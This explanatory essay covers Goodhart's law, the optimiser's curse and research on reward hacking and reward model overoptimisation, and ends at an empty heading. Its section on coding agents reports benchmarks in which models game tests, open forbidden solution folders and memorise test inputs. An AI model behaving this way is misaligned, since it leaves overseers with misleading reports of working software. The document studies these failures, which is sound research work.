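# Optimising one valuation when the right one is uncertain: Goodhart failures, hedging and worst-case evaluation

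## Why the top-scoring plan tends to disappoint

A valuation is a function that gives every outcome or plan a number for how good it is. Economists usually call this a utility function, and researchers who train AI systems often call it a reward function. An agent with a valuation can decide what to do by scoring each available plan and choosing the one with the highest score. An agent that must act repeatedly chooses a policy, which is a rule that fixes what it does in each situation, and it can score policies the same way.

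The people who build or instruct the agent would most want it to follow the true valuation, one that is correct about how good each outcome is, but they rarely know how to write it down. Some authors doubt that exactly one such valuation exists. The agent instead receives a proxy, a valuation that stands in for the true one. A bank regulator, for instance, cares whether banks would survive a crisis, but writes rules about capital reserves because accountants can count reserves. Designers who are unsure which of several valuations is correct can also list the plausible ones and give each a credence, the probability that it is the correct one.

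A proxy can track the true valuation well across all the plans people have examined and still be misleading about the plan that scores highest on it. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, and decision analysts know it as the optimiser's curse.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The better-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two examples in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*. If a regulator requires banks to hold reserves of 3%, accountants rearrange the balance sheets to make reserves, as the rule defines them, look as high as the law permits, and the regulator then learns much less from the figure about how stable the bank is. IBM once paid its programmers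 by the line of code, which weakened whatever link there had been between lines written and useful work.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) illustrates all four using height and basketball.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus a random error. A plan with a very high proxy score probably has both a high true value and a large error in its favour, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

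In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes the agent beyond the range in which anyone has seen the proxy and the goal move together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The missing terms hardly matter until the search moves away from the data. Another cause is a change of regime. A wind gauge may read accurately up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so the relation between measured wind and storm damage changes at high readings.

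Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the sport to grow taller makes this mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version for language models that involves a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would score an output. If informative answers happen to be long, the reward model may learn to score long answers higher, and selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

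The adversarial variant requires a second party with goals of its own. Once aspiring professionals know that scouts select on height, some will lie about theirs. The best-known story of this kind is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people supposedly collected by breeding cobras.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think the regressional kind is the easiest of these mechanisms to counter ("just use Bayes") and the extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger. But nearly every estimate contains noise, and decision analysts have worked out its effect exactly.

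### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider an analyst who compares several options using a limited study, which yields an estimate of each option's true value. They define true value as the expected value the analyst would find with unlimited time and money. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the analyst repeated the study many times, the estimates for any given option would average out to its true value. The analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate.

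Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, so an option picked in advance would match its estimate on average. But the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, and the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.85. The recommended option will therefore fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

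The gap widens as the number of options grows, but each added option widens it by less. The figures for up to ten options come from pages of Smith and Winkler reproduced in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. The last figure comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, as cited in a forum post, *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

| Options compared, all equally good | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
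|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The result does not depend on the bell curve or on equal true values. Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, sets out a short proof. Write x for an estimate and μ for a true value, and let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

x(w) − μ(w) ≥ x(w) − μ(b) ≥ x(b) − μ(b).

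The first step holds because b is at least as good as w, and the second holds because w has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero over the errors, since b is a fixed option with an unbiased estimate. So the left-hand side, the winner's overstatement, averages zero or more.

The curse is worst when the options have equal true values, because then errors alone determine which option scores highest. It weakens as the true values move apart, though less quickly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's figures, which were wrong because of a simulation error. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time. The average disappointment falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

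Errors that options share inflate the winner's estimate less than independent errors do. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the winner's estimate is half a point too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overstatement is zero. Options in real analyses often share inputs. For example, every plan for developing an oil field may rest on the same guess about how much oil is there.

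The decision may be sound even when the forecast of its value is too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). That holds when all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are much noisier than others, the choice itself goes wrong. In an example of Yudkowsky's, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five more are each worth minus $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. By the table above, the highest estimate will average about $12 among the good five and about $96 among the bad five, so an agent that goes by the raw estimates will usually pick a bad action.

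### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a view of the option's likely value held before the study. When the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the combination is a weighted average:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, with α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

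The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) works through an example about charities. True effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100, and estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50. The ratio of the second standard deviation to the first is 0.5, so α = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, α falls to 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

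The correction works because it is based on what the analyst knows when choosing. An unbiased estimate is right on average across repeated studies of an option whose true value is fixed. But the analyst has the estimates and doesn't know the true values. The revised figure is the average true value given those estimates. Because the choice of winner depends only on the estimates, knowing that an option won adds no information about its true value, and its revised figure is still right on average.

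In ten thousand simulated contests among 30 charities, titotal found that the raw estimate of the winner was typically about 50 lives, or roughly 25%, too high. After the correction, it was as likely to be too low as too high. The correction shrank every estimate by the same factor, so the ranking did not change. In a second set of simulations, half the charities had errors four times as large as the rest. The raw ranking put one of these poorly measured charities first 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and a donor who ignored that group saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the raw ranking. With the correction, a poorly measured charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a well-measured one, and following the corrected ranking did better than choosing from either group alone.

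All of this assumes that the prior is right. In the simulations, titotal set both spreads by hand, but a real evaluator sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. An analyst who ignores shared errors will also shrink the estimates too much. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, applies no explicit correction for the optimiser's curse, partly because of such difficulties. It does discount some weak evidence case by case. According to titotal, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence for that benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

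The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. With normal distributions, doubling an estimate from 250 to 500 doubles the revised figure from 200 to 400, so the shortfall grows but a higher score still points to a better option. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, with other distributions. If the error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores, so a higher score there tends to indicate a worse option. Under a power law, huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. An analyst who assumed a bell curve would confidently keep choosing the top option, and ordinary data contain few of the extreme cases that would expose the mistake.

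### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's Curse for what happens when a powerful optimiser maximises an imperfect proxy. Call the proxy U and the true valuation V, and suppose U is right on average but too high in some places and too low in others. An agent that looks for the highest U will tend to choose a plan for which U is high partly because V is high and partly because U exceeds V. This requires no ill will towards the designers, since large values of U are unusually common where the designers overestimated V.

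The charity evaluator had 30 options and random measurement errors. Here the errors are in the definition of the objective, so measuring U more accurately does not remove them, and a capable agent may search an enormous space of plans. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow with the agent's ability, because a wider search can find smaller loopholes. The result can be worse than disappointment if the agent over-optimises, which means raising the proxy past the point where the true valuation starts to fall. Researchers have since measured this effect in trained models.

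Shrinkage gives less protection against such an agent, because people also have to specify the prior and the assumed error spreads, and they can get these wrong. If the prior is far too favourable to some odd class of plans, a wide enough search will find that class. Yudkowsky extends the objection to an agent with credences over several valuations, since its designers can make mistakes in setting those up too.

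Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. Scott Garrabrant gave an example where it does little harm. If the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high true value, and will probably get a very high one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result on thick tails partly specifies when the curse applies, for errors that simply add to the goal.

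Another example is Yudkowsky's agent trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. A world full of microscopic smiley faces would score extremely well on smiles but contain almost no happiness. A world optimised for human happiness would contain more smiles than an ordinary one. So the best plan by the true valuation also scores fairly well on the proxy, but the plan that scores highest on the proxy is almost worthless. A designer who checked only that happy worlds contain many smiles would miss this problem.

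### Four plans and three valuations

In this invented example, an agent can carry out one of four plans, A to D. Its designers have narrowed the true valuation down to three candidates, V1, V2 and V3, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We assume that a point means the same on all three.

| Plan | V1 (credence 0.5) | V2 (credence 0.3) | V3 (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 20 |
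| C | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| D | 68 | 65 | 45 |

The scores contain no measurement error, and the only doubt is over which valuation is correct. Suppose the designers give the agent the most likely valuation, V1, as its proxy. The agent compares the plans' V1 scores of 100, 90, 55 and 68 and chooses A. Choosing A over B gains 10 points on V1, but loses 40 points if V2 is correct and 20 if V3 is. The agent ignores both losses because it uses only the V1 scores. There is a one-in-five chance that V3 is correct, in which case A is worth 0.

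## Estimating the loss from optimising one valuation

When the plans and the plausible valuations fit in a small table, the loss can be worked out by subtraction. An agent that follows V1 chooses plan A, which loses nothing if V1 is correct. If V2 is correct, A falls 55 points short of D, and if V3 is correct, it falls 55 points short of C. The designers assign a 50% probability to one of those two cases being true.

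Designers rarely have such a table. They have a proxy, a rough idea of what it leaves out, and an agent that will search through far more plans than people can score by hand. Theorists have proved results about the loss under explicit assumptions, and experimenters have measured it in small artificial environments and in language models. The proofs are useful only to the extent that their assumptions are realistic, and the measurements may not carry over to a different system.

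### Whether the proxy can mislead at all

The most basic check is whether the proxy and the true valuation ever disagree about which of two policies is better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement by one reward and is a loss by the other. Ties do not count as disagreement. In the table of four plans, every pair of valuations is hackable. Switching from B to A raises V1 but lowers V2 and V3, and switching from C to D raises V2 but lowers V3.

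Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more rewarded room and at worst leaves the kitchen uncleaned, so the owner's total can't fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

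Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can randomise. A policy that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 on the proxy, and the owner would also give it 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, but the owner would give it 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The argument is short for policies that can pick a plan at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose both rewards agree on the best and worst policies. Mixtures of those two form a scale from all worst to all best. Any other policy scores the same as one mixture under the first reward and one mixture under the second. If those mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the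 policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. If they coincide for every policy, the two rewards produce the same ranking.

The theorem still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or to policies that are almost deterministic. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

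Nearly every proxy a designer could write will therefore fail this check, which limits what a designer can learn from a failure. A proxy fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or the agent would never find either policy. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but the definition counts the proxy as hackable because that policy has a low proxy score and a high true value. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A designer also needs to know how much true value could be lost when the proxy and the true objective disagree.

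### When the proxy omits something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that ignore some of what people care about. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the rest, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

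If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into a rewarded one. The outcome may still be acceptable if the floors are high enough.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pick any level of true value u, however low. Optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true value down to u or below if two conditions hold:

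- For every level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

The compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails, the agent can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while the true value keeps returning to a fixed level or higher.

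As an example of both conditions, suppose a hospital divides 100 staff hours a week between treating patients and maintaining equipment. The true value is log₂(treatment hours) + log₂(maintenance hours), so doubling either one adds a point and halving it removes a point. The proxy counts only treatment hours, and the hospital starts with 20 hours of treatment and 80 of maintenance.

| Treatment hours (the proxy) | Maintenance hours | True value |
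|---|---|---|
| 20 (start) | 80 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.3 |
| 75 | 25 | 10.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Moving hours from maintenance into treatment raises the true value until the split is even. The value then falls, returning to its starting level at 80 hours of treatment and dropping without limit as maintenance approaches zero. If the law required at least 25 hours of maintenance, the agent would stop at 75 hours of treatment, and the hospital would be better off than at the start. If the true value were the total number of hours, every split would be worth the same and the agent could do no harm.

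The damage comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources used. They show that the compactness condition holds if value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, the resources needed for an extra unit never approach zero, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. In their example, a recommender system trades off advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They built a proxy from every possible pair of these attributes, and optimising each proxy eventually left the true value below where it began.

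In the same model, an incomplete proxy is safe to use for a while if it rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state and the agent doesn't waste resources. Small increases in the proxy then also increase the true value. At the hospital's starting point, an extra hour of treatment is worth about four times as much as an extra hour of maintenance, so it makes sense to reward treatment hours. At 50 hours each, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and the designers should change the proxy or stop optimising it.

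To apply the theorem to a real proxy, a designer needs to know which omitted goods compete with the rewarded ones for resources and how low each could fall. The theorem describes where an agent ends up if it optimises to the limit, but it doesn't predict how soon the decline begins.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

The hospital's value declined because of a curved value function. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a similar reversal can occur when everything is linear. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

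η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The average total reward of a policy is then the reward for each state and action, multiplied by the matching entry of η and summed. This makes it a linear function of η.

The occupancy measures of all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and maximising the reward means going as far in that direction as the polytope allows. Karwowski and colleagues compare a proxy with the true reward by the angle between their directions, after removing any component that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means the two rank all policies identically.

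An agent that starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest will at first move straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle to the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy. This may lower the true reward. Each new face changes the agent's direction again, which could also reverse the trend in the true reward.

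In a two-dimensional example, an agent has three hours for jobs. Easy jobs take one hour and hard jobs take two. The true reward is the number of hard jobs the agent does, and the proxy is the total number of jobs. Both numbers are averages, so they can be fractions. The angle between the two rewards is 45 degrees.

Starting from no jobs, the agent raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance in this space by increasing both kinds of job equally. It reaches one easy job and one hard job, which takes all three hours and raises the true reward from 0 to 1. From there it can raise the proxy only by replacing each hard job with two easy ones, so it ends with three easy jobs and a true reward of 0. If the proxy had given three points for a hard job and one for an easy job, the angle would have been about 18 degrees. Hard jobs would then have earned more points per hour than easy ones, and the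 agent would have ended with only hard jobs.

This geometry explains why optimising a proxy can eventually lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments to estimate how often that happens. They generated grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions and blended them to create ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy at many levels of pressure and checked whether the true reward at full pressure was lower than its earlier peak. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments.

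That figure describes random rewards in environments small enough to solve, so it is not the probability that a carefully designed proxy will fail. It also counts drops of any size. A proxy that barely resembles the true reward can lead to a poor result without any drop, so the absence of a drop does not mean that the loss is small. The angle is more useful for comparing proxies in the same environment, because a smaller angle makes a drop less likely. Karwowski and colleagues also use the angle to derive a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward can fall.

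### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer might try to avoid this by specifying the proxy in enough detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on the detail needed when a very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. They measure detail in bits, as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. The mutual information can't exceed the length of the message from which the agent builds the proxy, whether that is computer code or a set of human judgements.

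Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but does little damage. The second is the average reward when a capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to the true reward. They expect this to be much lower, because the agent would skilfully rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. A result is catastrophic if its expected reward falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

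To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ b), where D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x / y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x) / (1 − y)).

Here b is the average true reward from optimising the unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring about the outcome that is most attainable on average. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they are unrelated to what the environment makes attainable.

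The factor D reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy must also identify alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has to go through about a million safe outcomes to find one that is.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term b of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

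D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and dividing by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million of them. Stored as a file, though, this is only about 290 kilobytes. If attainability were one in a trillion, the requirement would be 2.3 trillion bits.

Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are far more demanding. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the entire record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. Their formula gives numbers that large only for extreme inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

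The result depends even more on the assumption of independent rewards. Real outcomes resemble each other, and a year in which a power grid runs smoothly is about as good if one log file has an extra line. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If an agent could reach some group one time in a hundred, the requirement in the worked case would fall from 2.3 million bits to 233.

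They argue that grouping will not help much in practice. In a deterministic environment where all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, a group is no easier to reach than any one member. But people's valuations may depend on broad features, such as whether the grid stays up with its safety systems intact. A group defined that way contains a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could reach at least one of them in almost any environment. The minimum would then be close to two bits, which rules out almost nothing. To use the bound, a designer must decide which of these descriptions fits the task.

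The theorem sets a minimum, so a proxy that exceeds it may still be unsafe. It applies to agents that optimise fully, but Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably restrained agent can beat the harmless baseline with very little information.

### Over-optimising reward models

Experiments on language models can compare the proxy with the true valuation if they use a cheap, consistent substitute for the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established the standard method in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then tracked the gold model's score as they optimised a language model against each proxy.

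They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. The original model serves as the reference policy, a known and tolerable way of behaving. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

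- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. After fitting it on samples of up to 1,000 answers, they correctly predicted the gold score for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, since a higher proxy score would then still point to a better answer.

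Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take an optimiser. They prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

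σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is now the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the ceiling. The ceiling also rises very slowly with more data. If pM is 1,000, it is 3.9 standard deviations, and ten times as much data raises it only to 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues then measured the effect of the amount of training data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a gold model of 70 billion parameters again stood in for human judgement. The best gold score each proxy could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the measurements support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

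Optimising a proxy doesn't always lower the true score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used tasks in which running a program reveals its true score. When they selected programs with a learned proxy in a tiny six-instruction language, the true score rose with the number of candidates up to about 512, then fell. In a much richer language, it levelled off instead. When they trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, the proxy reward climbed while the reward from executing the model's output fell by 90%.

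### Gaming tests in software

Coding agents are a more practical case, where the proxy is whether a program passes its tests and the true goal is working software that meets its specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating it. They told agents to follow the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of tasks that involved fixing real software projects when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

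On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a prompt that told the model to stop and explain any flawed test.

Newer models still cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, repeated ImpossibleBench with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found cheating rates of 78% to 100%. But the same four models cheated on at most 2% of tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and simple measures to close loopholes removed most of the cheating. An agent's cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

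Roth and colleagues also built their own benchmark. They left each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, and monitoring software recorded any access to it.

| Instruction to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files | Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| "There may be a loophole; avoid it" (paraphrased) | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| "Do not read this folder" (paraphrased) | 0% | 16.3% |

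The general warning is the realistic case because designers can't forbid a loophole they don't know about. It reduced the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for Gemini. The monitoring covered only the planted files, so agents may also have exploited other weaknesses.

Cheating rates measure how often an agent exploits a flawed proxy, but not how much value is lost when it does. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that loss. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a correct program would pass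 both sets.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap and in some settings widened it.

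Some of these failures were blatant, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Others may have been honest failures to make the parts of a program work together. The gap in pass rates does not distinguish the two, but this matters little for estimating the loss, because in both cases the visible score overstates what the software is worth. A team can measure this gap for its own agent by holding back tests that combine features, then comparing pass rates on the visible and held-back tests as it allows the agent more attempts.

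## Choosing which valuations to include

Designers who distrust their proxy can give the agent a candidate set, the valuations they treat as possibly correct. The three candidates in the table of four plans were assumed, but real designers have to build the set. Whatever method they use, they have to assume they got something right, such as the training environment or the list of features that matter.

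### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice doesn't think of lava, so she doesn't include a penalty for it. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive straight through lava.

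The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in training:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ).

Here w lists the weights that the true reward might give to features such as grass, and φ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows the proxy. The product w·φ is therefore the true reward that the proxy earns in training. The number β reflects how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each set of weights:

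P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

Alice's training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero whichever proxy she writes. The lava weight therefore cancels out of the formula and stays as uncertain as it was in the prior. Candidates drawn from this distribution will tend to have similar weights for grass but different weights for lava.

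Computing Z(w) takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a new planning problem for each possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first samples a limited number of proxies. The second treats the proxy's training behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the weights from those demonstrations.

The tests used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of each test map. To plan for the worst case, the robot gave each square the lowest value that any sampled candidate valuation assigned it. In the simplest version, one feature identified lava directly. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fitted the proxy to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. In both versions, the robot entered lava less often than one that maximised the proxy. All the methods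 did worse when the designer first used a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants. The method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, not systematic ones. The experiment involved no human designers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, the reward error consistently shrank as the model of the person improved.

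### Features, angles and fitted models

Designers who know which features matter, but not how much, can treat each combination of weights as a candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose user would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the right flight from a training list, a $7 nonstop. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one in training, and it buys one from the next list. A set of all weightings of price, stops and overnight travel would include her true preferences. But if she also cared about legroom, no weighting of those three features would capture that.

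Another approach is to include every reward that is close enough to the proxy. Closeness can mean a high correlation with the proxy or, as Karwowski and colleagues measure it, a small angle to it. In their example of easy and hard jobs, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 45 degrees. A set that extends 45 degrees from the proxy contains every reward that penalises neither kind of job, including the true one. A 40-degree set misses the true reward, and a 60-degree set adds rewards that penalise hard jobs. So the designer has to judge, without knowing the true reward, how far the proxy might be from it.

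A team that learns its reward model from human judgements can train several models on the same data and keep them all. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) expects such models to agree closely on plans like those people have judged, and to differ more on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement can therefore be a warning that a plan is unfamiliar, though models trained on the same data may share the errors in it.

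### Rival ethical theories

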